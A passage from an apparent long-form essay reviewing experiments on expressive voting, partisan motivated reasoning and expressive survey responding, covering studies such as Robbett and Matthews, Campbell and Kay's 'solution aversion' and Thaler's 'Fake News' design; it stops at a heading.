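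People also disagree about which option is the moral one. In *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy*, Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2016) had voters choose between an equal distribution of income and an unequal one with a higher total. They varied the size of the electorate and found expressive choices among left-wing voters but not among right-wing ones. In *Non-Instrumental Voting*, Ungureanu, Roescu and Volacu reported roughly the opposite from 19 laboratory sessions. Right-wing voters were more expressive, especially when they couldn't decide the result, and the behaviour faded as the sessions went on. Since the two experiments found the effect on opposite sides of politics, it probably depends a good deal on how each experiment presents the options.

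Voters in real elections occasionally have no chance of deciding the result. In some French presidential elections, people in overseas territories voted after mainland exit polls had revealed the likely winner. Rebecca Morton and colleagues estimated that this news reduced turnout by about 11%. Many people still voted, which is good evidence that they had reasons other than changing the result. It is weaker evidence about whether the news changed which candidate they chose.

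A grant report on Grantome describes an experiment much like the one by Gerber and colleagues, and possibly the same one. In it, changing voters' beliefs about their chance of casting the deciding vote did not change which candidate they voted for. But if voters thought this chance was small both before and after, a selfish voter had no reason to switch.

### Knowing what the options do

In nearly all these experiments, everyone knew the relevant facts. Someone who voted to donate $10 knew what she would lose and what the charity would gain, so she had little opportunity to form biased beliefs about those facts, even if she voted expressively.

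A clear success in these experiments would therefore support Brennan and Lomasky more than Caplan, but a clear failure would not show that people keep their political beliefs honest. The experiments test whether people respond to their chance of deciding the vote, which both theories require. The weak response also gives some reason to doubt Caplan's theory, because people who hardly change their choices when told the exact odds may not adjust their beliefs to odds they have never worked out. Caplan could answer that people learn to be careful through painful mistakes, and that an hour in a laboratory gives them no time to learn.

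Momsen and Ohndorf (2020), in *Expressive Voting vs. Self-Serving Ignorance*, came closer to testing beliefs by letting people avoid learning how much their choice helped the climate. Participants chose between two options that differed in how much they paid the participants and how much they contributed to offsetting carbon emissions. Some chose alone, some chose for a group, and others voted in small or large groups. When participants could see the carbon contribution, they made greener choices if their votes were less likely to decide the outcome. This effect disappeared when they could avoid the information, according to the published version, *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*.

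Momsen and Ohndorf found that voters in large groups used this opportunity to stay ignorant, and they argue that ignorance, like a green vote, let people think well of themselves. This supports part of the thesis, since people with little influence avoided an inconvenient fact. But their avoidance is odd, because a green vote in a large group would have cost them almost nothing. As in Shayo and Harel's experiment, people seem to have still treated a vote that was unlikely to decide the outcome as if their own money depended on it.

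The wish to express something can also affect how people judge arguments. Mechtenberg, in *Self-Signaling in Moral Voting*, studied a Swiss vote on subsidies for farmers who let their cows keep their horns. A message that made a yes vote reflect better on the voter led people to agree more with the arguments for the subsidies, and more of them later said they had voted yes. The experiment didn't vary the chance that one vote would decide the result, so it shows how the wish to express something might change beliefs, but not that the low chance in elections makes this more likely.

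### Voting on facts

The closest test of the thesis is by Robbett and Matthews (2018), in *Partisan bias and expressive voting*. In May and June 2016, they asked American Democrats and Republicans multiple-choice questions about subjects such as climate change, immigration and police shootings. Each question had a correct answer. One, for example, asked how far the average global temperature had risen.

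Some participants answered as individuals and got a cash bonus if they were right. Others answered as voters in a small group and got the bonus if a majority of the group was right. A voter could therefore give her party's favoured answer, be wrong, and still get the bonus. The answers were anonymous, so participants could not use them to impress friends.

On most questions, voters tended to give answers that favoured their own party, and Democrats and Republicans differed substantially. People who answered as individuals were much less partisan and far more likely to be right on questions whose correct answers were awkward for their party. *The partisan pandemic* (Robbett and Matthews, 2020), an article about this research for general readers, also reports that Republicans were on balance more expressive than Democrats.

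Voters in such an experiment have much more influence than voters in an election. Suppose a group has nine members, each with a 50% chance of being right. One member's answer decides the result if the other eight split evenly, which happens 27% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of being right, it happens 14% of the time. With a bonus of 25 cents, a voter who knows the truth but gives a wrong answer loses about 3 to 7 cents in expectation. That is tiny, but on the earlier figures it is at least 2,000 times what an average American voter loses by voting the wrong way on a policy worth $1,000 to her. Voters may also overestimate their influence, as Duffy and Tavits' students did. If people become more partisan after such a small loss of influence, the effect could be larger in an election.

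In the group of nine with even odds, a correct answer has a 27% chance of winning the bonus for all nine people, which makes it worth nearly two and a half bonuses to the group. Someone who cared about the others as much as herself should therefore be more careful as a voter than as an individual, but the participants in 2016 were less careful. Perhaps they cared little about small bonuses for strangers, or perhaps they didn't think about them. Either way, the result counts against the argument that concern for the rest of the country will make voters careful, although people may well take a war or a recession more seriously than a quiz.

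### Free and costly information

Robbett and Matthews also gave some voters access to information that could correct their answers. This helps separate uninformed voters, who should change their votes once they know the answer, from expressive and biased voters, who may not.

When information was available, the partisan gaps were smaller and more answers were correct, especially when the information was free. Part of the original gap therefore seems to have come from people who didn't know the answer and guessed in their party's favour. The improvement is hard to explain if every partisan voter was merely expressing support for their party. It also suggests that many of them were not determined to deny the facts, at least when they had in front of them the answer to a quiz question, which is much harder to dismiss than a study of factory emissions.

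When voters had to pay for information, they generally didn't buy it, as Downs would have predicted. If the answer raised a person's chance of being right from 50% to 100%, it would be worth 12.5 cents to an individual playing for 25 cents, but only about 3.4 cents to one of the nine voters.

### COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, Robbett and Matthews asked more than 600 Americans about the pandemic, expecting the two parties to agree on the facts. One question was how many COVID-19 tests the United States had carried out per million residents. Italy had carried out about 3,000, and the correct answer for the United States was between 100 and 2,000. Voters got a bonus if at least five people in a random group of nine were right.

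The table shows the percentage who said that the United States had tested at least as many people as Italy, the answer most favourable to the Trump administration.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in a group | 34.2% | 14.2% | 20.0 points |
| Individuals | 33.7% | 12.6% | 21.1 points |

The gap between the parties' supporters was just as large when each person's answer alone determined whether they got paid. Robbett and Matthews found a similar pattern for a question about the death rate, and concluded that supporters of different parties genuinely held different beliefs about the pandemic. They suggest that the danger may have outweighed people's usual urge to express support for their party, and that conflicting reports in the first weeks may have led people to believe different accounts. They call both explanations speculation.

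The second explanation seems better. If all fear did was stop people from cheering, voters should have become as accurate as individuals had been in 2016. Instead, individuals were as partisan as voters. The question about tests may also have been harder. Scientists had reported on global temperatures for decades, whereas the number of tests changed every week, and paying people can't make them remember a figure they never learned. Robbett and Matthews reply that the 2016 questions were just as prominent in politics, but people can follow a prominent subject without knowing the numbers.

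The result is also less certain than it looks. If the 600 respondents were split evenly among the four groups in the table, the change in the gap has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the gap could have shrunk by half among individuals without the experiment detecting it. The article's question is whether Americans live in "alternative realities", but about two-thirds of Republicans did not choose the flattering answers.

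COVID-19 may not be the only exception. In a recent study, Graham found that a $2 reward for accuracy barely reduced the gap between partisans' views of the economy after Donald Trump returned to office, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*.

### Honesty, effort or belief

The smaller gap among individuals in 2016 has at least three possible explanations. Voters may have known the truth but enjoyed giving a partisan answer, which is how Robbett and Matthews interpret most of the difference. Individuals may have thought harder and remembered facts that voters didn't try to recall. Or voters may have believed their answers, because they let themselves be persuaded when they had less to lose. Only the third explanation fits Caplan's biased voter, although someone who avoids thinking hard because she likes her first answer comes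 close. Caplan has treated studies that pay survey respondents for accuracy as experimental support for his book, while admitting that the researchers think they are testing sincerity.

A later experiment shows how readily partisans look for the truth when only they gain from it. In *Partisan Political Beliefs and Social Learning*, Robbett, Colón and Matthews (2022) paid 1,140 Democrats and Republicans 25 cents for each correct answer to five true-or-false questions about subjects such as voter fraud in Georgia and unemployment under Trump. Before each answer, participants could see either how five other people had answered or a hint from a computer. The hint was right 55%, 75% or 95% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew how accurate theirs was.

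With the nearly useless 55% hint, most people preferred to consult members of their own party or a mixture of both parties, and fewer than 40% wanted to hear from the other party. With the 95% hint, only about one in eight consulted other people at all. Accuracy with this hint was 26.1 percentage points higher than in an earlier group that had received no help. With the 55% hint, accuracy hardly improved, even though most people had consulted others.

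Party loyalty affected whom people trusted. When most of the five fellow partisans gave a wrong answer that was also bad for their party, participants still followed them two-thirds of the time. People who only wanted to hear good news about their party would have ignored that answer. Robbett and colleagues conclude that people consult others mainly to find the right answer, which fits accuracy motives better than directional ones.

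But nobody in this experiment answered as a voter, so it can't show whether people would have ignored the computer when they had less influence. It also doesn't show that they believed the computer. A Republican who thinks that Georgia's election was fraudulent can still follow a hint that is right 95% of the time, collect 25 cents and think the quiz is wrong. The individuals in the 2016 experiment may also have given the answers they thought the experimenters would pay for.

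Varying when people learn their role would help separate these explanations. An experimenter could give everyone the same unfamiliar evidence and tell half of them before they read it, and the other half afterward, whether they will decide alone or vote in a large group. If voters distort the evidence because their votes hardly count, the difference between voters and lone deciders should be larger among those who knew their role beforehand, as it was for the people in Bénabou's traffic-accident example who knew which side they would represent. If voters are only cheering, the timing shouldn't matter. After the vote, the experimenter could pay everyone for an accurate private estimate. Voters who had been cheering would now give the accurate answer, while those who had persuaded themselves would repeat their mistake.

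Even this experiment would cover only beliefs that people form in an afternoon. A partisan who has spent twenty years reading newspapers she agrees with, with no prospect of deciding an election, may be unable to give an unbiased answer even when offered a bonus for one. The unchanged gap over COVID-19 is therefore equally consistent with Caplan's theory and with people having trusted different sources in good faith.

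## Does partisan disagreement show that preferences bias reasoning?

Republicans and Democrats may have disagreed about COVID-19 testing because they wanted different answers, or because they trusted different sources. Surveys can't separate these explanations because researchers don't know what evidence each respondent has seen. Psychologists have therefore given both sides the same evidence and compared their reactions.

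### The same studies, opposite verdicts

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Everyone read about two invented studies of whether the penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted it. The other compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where one state in each pair had the penalty and the other didn't. For half the students, the before-and-after study found deterrence and the study of neighbours didn't. For the other half, the experimenters swapped the findings, so a preference for one method couldn't explain the experiment's results.

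Students on both sides of the death penalty debate thought that the study they agreed with was better done and more convincing. By the end, supporters said they were more confident that the death penalty deters murder, and opponents said they were more confident that it doesn't. Le Yaouanq stresses this change in factual beliefs because shared evidence should normally bring people's beliefs closer together.

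Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that students might doubt a surprising study. They thought the mistake was to judge the evidence by an opinion and then use that evidence to strengthen the opinion. But the students only reported how far they thought their views had moved. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, students again said their views had become more extreme, but comparing their opinions before and after showed little sign of it.

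Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) studied how students handle arguments about gun control and affirmative action. When students could choose what to read, knowing only which group had made each argument, they tended to choose their own side. When they had to read both sides, they spent longer on opposing arguments, wrote more objections to them and rated them as weaker. These tendencies were stronger among students who knew more about politics.

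Peter Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined 51 experiments of this general kind, with more than 18,000 participants. Liberals and conservatives both judged the same information more favourably when it suited their politics, and to almost the same degree. The pattern is therefore well established, but if the experiments all share the same ambiguity, combining them doesn't explain the pattern.

### Arithmetic and gun control

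Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers are less biased. They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary skin cream trial.

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream did harm. It seems to work because 223 is by far the largest number, and most people got the answer wrong. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

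People who were better with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did much better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, doing the arithmetic only when they dislike the answer that first seems right.

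The idea that bias grows with numeracy became a popular explanation for why educated partisans disagree so much, but it has not held up well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) did not confirm it. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans.

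Cognitive ability may still make bias worse on some subjects. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher ability are better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicts their position on the issue. On some topics, though, higher ability went with more motivated reasoning, and complicated topics produced more of it than simple ones. These findings don't show that clever people are more biased in general. They are compatible with Kunda's view that people need a reasonable-looking case for what they want to believe, since complicated subjects offer more material for building one.

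There is also a simpler explanation for the original result. Someone who already believes that gun bans reduce crime will be surprised by figures that seem to show the opposite, and will check them even if they have no preference for either answer.

### Disagreement without a wish

Suppose a university study finds the factory's emissions harmful, and a study by an industry institute finds them harmless. A teacher and an engineer both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the emissions are harmful, and neither cares what the town decides. The teacher thinks university studies are right 80% of the time and industry studies 60% of the time. The engineer thinks industry studies are right 80% of the time and university studies 60% of the time.

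For the teacher, the university study multiplies the odds of harm by 4 and the industry study divides them by 1.5, which leaves odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of harm. The same calculation gives the engineer a 27% chance. Le Yaouanq's supporter and opponent of regulation reached the same two beliefs when each suppressed the study they disliked. An experimenter who knew only what the four people had read and concluded could not tell which two had deceived themselves.

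Prior beliefs can also affect how good a study looks, even to readers with no opinion about its source. Suppose half of all studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are worthless and report harm half the time regardless of the truth. Now a study reports harm.

| Reader's prior belief in harm | Chance that the study is sound | New belief in harm |
|---|---|---|
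| 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 20% | 34% | 37% |

Both readers have reasoned correctly, but one thinks the study is probably sound and the other thinks it is probably worthless. This could explain why Lord, Ross and Lepper's students rated the studies so differently. It doesn't explain why the students moved further apart, because both readers in the table became more worried. If an equally credible reassuring study followed, the readers would return to 80% and 20%. Explaining the students' polarisation without assuming bias therefore requires something more, such as the difference in trust between the teacher and the engineer.

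Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that this problem affects most of the well-known experiments. Experimenters can randomly assign what people read but not their politics, and people with different politics usually start with different factual beliefs and trust different sources. In three later experiments, Tappin and colleagues asked people about their prior beliefs and controlled for them statistically. Political identity still affected how people judged the evidence. People who were better at reasoning relied more on their prior beliefs, but not more on their political identity.

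Adjusting for prior beliefs could understate or overstate the bias. If a person's wishes have shaped her beliefs for twenty years, removing the effect of those beliefs also removes much of the bias. If the survey measures prior beliefs badly, some of their influence will look like an effect of identity.

Andrew Little, who co-wrote the accountability model mentioned earlier, makes a similar point mathematically. Someone whose wishes affect her beliefs can react to news in the same way as an unbiased person with a different prior. Better statistics alone won't distinguish them. The experimenter must know their priors or change something that should affect only the biased person's beliefs.

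Trust in sources doesn't explain everything. *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media* describes an experiment in which Americans read true or false information attributed to CNN, Fox News or no source. Whatever their party, they did not judge the information simply by its source. People also disagree about things they can observe for themselves. Le Yaouanq cites surveys in which Democrats tended to say that the weather where they lived had become warmer, while Republicans said the opposite. This disagreement could still come from prior beliefs, since expecting warmer weather might make someone notice the hot days.

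Some distrust looks more like dislike. In experiments on taxation and trade, people found economic advice less persuasive if its source disagreed with them about abortion or transgender rights. But agreeing with the source about abortion didn't make its advice more persuasive, though it should have if people were inferring, perhaps reasonably, that someone who is wrong about abortion has poor judgement in general.

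### When opponents learn the same facts

People who strongly resist unwelcome facts might become more wrong when corrected. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a case in 2010. Some participants read a summary of an official report that concluded Iraq had no active programme of weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Liberals who read it became less likely to believe in the programme, but conservatives became more likely to believe in it. Liberals also resisted a correction, as those who wrongly believed that President Bush had banned stem cell research didn't change their minds when they read one.

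Political scientists call the conservatives' reaction a *backfire effect*, and it is rare. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none backfired. Nyhan has since agreed that backfire can't explain why political misperceptions last so long.

Guess and Coppock (2020) studied the death penalty again with nearly 700 people, randomly varying how many studies supporting deterrence and how many contradicting it each person read. Lord, Ross and Lepper had given all their students one study on each side, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two. Among people with moderate opinions, each supportive study raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on the answer scale, and each contrary study lowered it by about the same amount.

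On average, the 183 people with extreme opinions also moved in the direction of the evidence, but the estimates for them are much less certain. After adjustment for their earlier opinions and backgrounds, a supportive study raised their belief by 0.15 points, with a margin of error of about 0.33. A small backfire effect among extremists could therefore have gone unnoticed, but the results show no sign of a large one.

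Alexander Coppock reports a similar pattern across many experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). When supporters and opponents of a policy receive the same information, their views usually shift in the same direction and by similar amounts. They still disagree afterwards because their initial views differed.

The same pattern appears even on climate change, which ought to be a hard case for this view. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* reports tests of 11 ways to influence climate views, involving 51,224 people in 60 countries. Liberals believed in climate change more than conservatives did, but the interventions' effects on belief did not differ significantly between the two groups. Across 76 American experiments with about 76,000 participants, attempts to change climate attitudes had an average effect of only 0.08 standard deviations, and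 political affiliation made no significant difference to that effect. Support for climate policies moved even less than belief in climate change, so changing someone's mind about the facts may do little to change how they vote.

These results rule out partisans routinely rejecting unwelcome evidence or moving against it, but they don't rule out a milder bias. If an opponent of regulation gives the alarming factory study half its proper weight, he moves from 50% to 67%, while a supporter who gives it full weight moves from 50% to 80%. Both move in the same direction, but the opponent is biased. Such a bias is also hard to detect because average effects are small. If one side moved by 0.08 standard deviations and the other by half as much, the experimenter would have to detect a difference of only 0.04.

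### Changing the solution but not the science

A more direct test for bias is to keep the evidence the same and change what it implies for policy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) gave participants the same scientific claim, that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some participants then read about solutions that relied on government regulation, and others about solutions that relied on the free market. Campbell and Kay asked participants how far they expected temperatures to rise.

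Only 22% of Republicans accepted the scientific estimate when the proposed solution was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the solution. Troy Campbell explained the result in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014): "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

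In the factory town, researchers could run this experiment by giving every opponent of regulation the same alarming study. They would tell a random half that the remedy is a team of inspectors, and the rest that the factory can fit a profitable filter. The remedy has no bearing on whether the emissions are harmful. Because the split is random, the two groups should have the same prior beliefs and trust in scientists, on average. If the group told about inspectors doubts the science more, prior beliefs and general distrust can't explain it.

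Campbell and Kay's experiment is so important to the claim that preferences bias beliefs because it comes much closer to changing a preference while holding everything else constant. It compared similar people who were considering different policies, whereas Lord, Ross and Lepper compared people who differed in many ways.

Campbell and Kay found a related pattern when they asked about the health effects of pollution. They also found that people who expected climate policy to harm the economy were more sceptical about climate change, though the causation could run in either direction. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control played down how common violent break-ins were when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws. Both sides can therefore doubt a problem when they dislike its solution, as Le Yaouanq's model predicts.

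The main weakness is that a solution can reveal something about the person who proposes it. A conservative who reads that climate change calls for regulation may conclude that a liberal wrote the article, and trust its science less. The experiments on abortion and economic advice suggest that people react to sources this way. An experimenter could avoid the problem by having one person report the science and an unconnected person propose the solution.

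The two climate solutions also differed in economic outlook, not just ideology. Le Yaouanq describes the free-market version as having the United States lead the world in green industry with no damage to its economy, and the other version as calling for policies to reduce emissions. Some Republicans may have been responding to the better economic news. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2010 that people accept climate science more readily when they also read about possible solutions than when they read only about dire consequences. The Republicans' belief would still be motivated, but by hope rather than a dislike of government.

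The size of the effect also calls for caution. If opinions follow a bell curve, a rise from 22% to 55% is a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, more than ten times the average effect in the 76 climate experiments. This shift is for Republicans only, who had more reason to respond, but even so the true effect is probably much smaller.

Other experiments support the general idea, although none that measures factual belief is as clear. Donald Braman and colleagues found in 2012 that the partisan gap over climate change narrowed when people read about geo-engineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counteract warming. *Not My Pandemic* extended the test to COVID-19. In September 2020, 438 Americans watched a one-minute video about either government regulation or market competition as a response to the pandemic. They then gave their own estimates of how many Americans would have died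 by the end of the year, after seeing experts' forecasts of 280,000 if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't.

Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video than after the government one, while liberals' estimates hardly depended on the video. But the video's effect differed significantly by political ideology only in the forecast where people followed the guidelines, and by support for free markets only in the forecast where they didn't. If dislike of regulation were strongly affecting people's view of the danger, both measures should have mattered for both forecasts.

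In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) started with issues on which liberals and conservatives didn't yet disagree. In four experiments, pairing these issues with liberal or conservative solutions polarised opinion on them. People thought a problem mattered less if they disliked the solution and more if they liked it. The second reaction is like that of the enthusiast for intervention who would welcome news that the factory is harmful. Because the issues were neutral at first, old partisan opinions are a less likely explanation for the disagreement.

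However, Kafka and colleagues measured how important or worrying people found each issue, and a sensible person's answer may depend on the solution. If the only remedy for a minor illness is dangerous surgery, the illness deserves less of a doctor's attention, but it is just as common. The experiments are good evidence that policies can polarise people's priorities, but only indirect evidence that policies polarise factual beliefs.

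### A message with nothing to learn from

Economists have often tested for motivated reasoning by giving people partly reliable news and checking whether they respond more to good news than to bad. Some studies found that they do, and others found no difference. The results may be mixed partly because people tend to respond too little to any news, which can hide a smaller effect of their wishes. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by using a message that an unbiased person should learn nothing from.

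In one question, participants read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, and estimated the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each gave the *median* of their beliefs, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose someone answers 50. She then reads, "The answer is greater than your previous guess of 50." The message comes either from a source called True News, which is always right, or from one called Fake News, which is always wrong. She judges how likely it is to be from True News.

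True News would send this message if the rate was above 50, and Fake News would send it if the rate was below 50. She has said these are equally likely, so the message gives her no reason to favour either source. The same would be true of a message that the rate was below 50. But if she wants crime to have risen under Obama, she may be more inclined to believe the first message than the second.

The design works however extreme a person's prior belief is, because it uses her own guess as the dividing line. A Republican who guesses 65 and a Democrat who guesses 45 get messages about different numbers, and neither has reason to trust "greater" more than "less". Someone who clings to old opinions or responds too little to evidence should also trust "greater" and "less" equally.

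In June 2018, Thaler ran the experiment online with 987 Americans who passed checks on their attention and understanding. Most of the analysis leaves out the 90 who rated the two parties equally. The questions covered crime, refugees, racial discrimination, gun laws and five other political subjects. On average, people thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their party. The bias was clear on eight of the nine subjects and was larger for stronger partisans. Thaler estimated it at about 4 points for someone who rated the parties almost equally and about 14 points for someone who rated one at 100 and the other at zero. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

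People also trusted Fake News more than True News on political questions, by 6 percentage points. The design explains this result. When someone's guess is too high, the Fake News message is that the answer is even higher. If her wishes had already pushed her guess upwards, she would find that message attractive. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people didn't trust Fake News more.

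Half of the participants could change their guesses after reading the message. They were more likely to follow a message if it suited their party, and if it moved their guess away from the average rather than towards it. So a message with no useful information made people disagree more.

Thaler considered several ways an unbiased person could produce these results. People might not understand what a median is, but the bias was about the same among those whose guesses fell exactly in the middle of the range they gave. Another possibility, harder to rule out, is that people's first guesses were too moderate. A Republican who expects 60 might write 57 after reading the figure 54 in the question, and would then be right to trust a message saying "greater". If people generally shaded their guesses towards the average, the same pattern should have appeared on neutral questions, and it didn't. However,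 this doesn't fully rule out that the figures printed in the political questions influenced people's guesses.

People might also have thought harder on reaching the second page and remembered facts that favoured their party. But Thaler found no sign that they thought longer about welcome messages, since they spent 14.6 seconds on those and 14.8 seconds on unwelcome ones. Thaler also thinks they were not simply cheering for their party, because they could have done that in their first guess and would then have had no reason to move further in its favour.

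The experiment has other limits. It tests two things together, whether people have a wish and whether Thaler has guessed it correctly. It can't distinguish someone with a strong wish from someone who is easily swayed by a weak one. Someone who said 54.5% when they should have said 50% would also lose only about 0.2 points out of 100 on average, so the result shows that people are biased when bias is barely penalized.

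A more important limit for the thesis about voting is that Thaler measured party loyalty rather than policy preference. A Republican who believes that refugees commit more crime gains a debating point, but she also has to believe that her country is more dangerous. Her wish for a safe country would push her towards the opposite belief. She may want to believe in the danger because it justifies restricting immigration, or only because her party says so, and Thaler's experiment can't distinguish these motives.

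A bias of 9 points is modest next to the much larger gaps in political surveys. Thaler's model treats a wish as an extra piece of evidence that arrives with the news. The average wish then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with 4 for the alarming factory study. The study would take a supporter of regulation from 50% to 83% and an opponent from 50% to 77%. Because both would move in the same direction by similar amounts, an experiment of ordinary size would probably find no bias.

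But suppose the same wish affects how people read ten studies, five alarming and five reassuring. An unbiased reader would stay at 50%, while the supporter would reach 86% and the opponent would fall to 14%. This assumes that the wish has its full effect each time, which nobody has shown. If it does, a bias nearly invisible in one experiment could produce a large disagreement after years of mixed news. The bias would have much less effect if most studies pointed the same way, because a ratio of 4 soon outweighs a ratio of 1.2.

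An experimenter could combine Thaler's design with Campbell and Kay's to test whether policy preferences bias reasoning. The experimenter would tell half of the participants that a high answer would lead to more regulation, and the other half that it would lead to a subsidy for private inventors. Each participant would then read a message saying that the answer was above or below their own guess. Their prior beliefs would give them no reason to favour either message, and the message would come from the same two sources under either policy. If opponents of regulation trusted the "above" message less when a high answer meant regulation than when it meant a subsidy, this would be hard to explain by anything except their dislike of the policy.

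## Do partisans believe the convenient answers they give?

Most researchers who run experiments on partisan reasoning assume that people believe the answers they give. That assumption is risky because some partisans may be like the misreporting voter in the factory town, who accepts the alarming study but hides his belief from the pollster. If most partisans are like him, surveys overstate how much political preferences distort beliefs.

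Researchers usually look for this kind of expressive responding by offering some respondents a reward for accuracy and comparing their answers with everyone else's. If the reward narrows the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, some of the original gap can't have been a fixed difference in belief, but it is much harder to work out what that part was instead.

### Lying and guessing

Some partisans may misreport their beliefs on purpose, which political scientists call *partisan cheerleading*. A Republican who knows that unemployment has fallen under a Democratic president might say it has risen, because he enjoys criticising the president or doesn't want a poll to make the president look good.

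Others may use *congenial inference*, working out an answer on the spot in a way that suits their party. Few people know the unemployment rate, so when a pollster asks, they build an answer from whatever comes to mind. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, describe a Democrat who doesn't know the rate but knows that a Republican is president, and concludes that it must be high. Her answer is sincere, but if she had more reason to be accurate, she might realise that this is a poor way to estimate unemployment, or think of friends who had recently found jobs.

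A reward for accuracy could change both the cheerleader's answer and the guesser's. The cheerleader has an accurate belief and hides it, so his wishes have distorted only his answer and not his belief. The guesser resembles Caplan's biased voter because she believes what she says and would have thought more carefully if she had something to lose by being wrong.

### Two photographs

The clearest evidence of lying comes from Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks. Donald Trump had claimed that his 2017 inauguration drew a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's in 2009. Schaffner and Luks showed people a photograph of each crowd, labelled only "Image A" and "Image B", and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, yet 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters.

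The answer was in front of respondents, so they didn't have to remember or infer anything. Carelessness could explain the difference only if Trump voters were far more careless than everyone else. So about one in eight Trump voters seems to have given an answer they could see was false.

Malka and Adelman (2022) point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that the great majority of Trump voters answered correctly. But the photographs were unlabelled, so only people who recognised them could use them to express support for Trump. This may be why the difference between Trump and Clinton voters was 25 percentage points among people with a college education and only 9 points among the rest. Malka and Adelman think that politically engaged people are also keener to express their loyalty, and both explanations could be true.

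Official records can expose false answers too. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, Enrijeta Shino and colleagues asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person.

These methods work only when researchers can be almost certain what people know. Researchers can't use a photograph, for example, to find out whether a protectionist secretly accepts the benefits of free trade.

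### Paying for correct answers

Researchers can offer money on a much wider range of subjects. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, start with a model of what the money should do. A respondent chooses between an answer that flatters her party and one that doesn't. She likes telling the truth, she likes cheering for her party, and she may earn a payment if she is right. Let *p* be the probability she gives to her party's answer, *c* the pleasure of cheering, and *I* the payment, in units where an answer she is sure of gives her a satisfaction of 1. Her party's answer is then worth (1 + I)p + c to her and the other answer is worth (1 + I)(1 − p), so she gives her party's answer if

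c > (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

Suppose she thinks her party's answer has only a 10% chance of being right. Without payment, she gives it if *c* is above 0.8. A payment worth 1 raises this threshold to 1.6, so anyone whose *c* lies between the two switches to the answer she thinks is more likely to be right. If she thinks the chance is 45%, the payment raises the threshold only from 0.1 to 0.2. Someone who has no idea, and so puts the chance at 50%, will give her party's answer however large the payment is, because the other answer is no more likely to earn it. Democrats and Republicans who are equally ignorant can therefore still disagree when researchers pay them for correct answers.

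Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment during the 2008 presidential campaign, with 419 Democrats and Republicans. People had 20 seconds to answer each question, such as how casualties in Iraq had changed over the past year. For about half of them, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. On the eight questions that clearly divided the parties, the average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was 11.8% of the answer scale without the reward and 5.3% with it, a fall of 55%. They estimate that a correct answer was worth about 17 cents, which means that many people were evidently willing to give up their party's answer for very little money.

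In a second experiment, in 2012, Bullock and colleagues paid participants between ten cents and a dollar for each correct answer. The partisan gap was 14.5% of the scale without payment and 5.8% with it, a 60% reduction. Because some people didn't know the answers, the researchers offered another group the same payment for correct answers and a smaller, certain payment for answering "don't know". In that group the gap was 2.8%, about 80% smaller than without payment. They concluded that the parties' factual disagreements may be "more illusory than real".

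The 80% figure is the weakest support for that conclusion. People who could earn money by saying "don't know" did so nearly half the time, and Bullock and colleagues counted each of those answers as neutral between the parties. Counting a random half of the other paid group's answers as neutral would have cut that group's gap from 5.8% to 2.9%, almost exactly the gap they found among people who were paid for "don't know".

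Saying "don't know" for money doesn't prove that someone has no opinion, either. Suppose a correct answer pays 60 cents and "don't know" pays 20. Someone whose best guess has a 25% chance of being right would earn 15 cents on average by giving it, so she does better by saying "don't know." She may still sincerely think that unemployment went up. Malka and Adelman similarly object that some people who say "don't know" for the money would otherwise have given an honest guess based on which party they trust.

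They also report that payment didn't make the answers in Bullock and colleagues' experiments any more accurate. That is surprising if partisans had been hiding what they knew, since payment should have led them to reveal it. But Democrats and Republicans may have privately shared the same mistaken belief, in which case payment would make their answers agree without making them more accurate.

### Asking nicely

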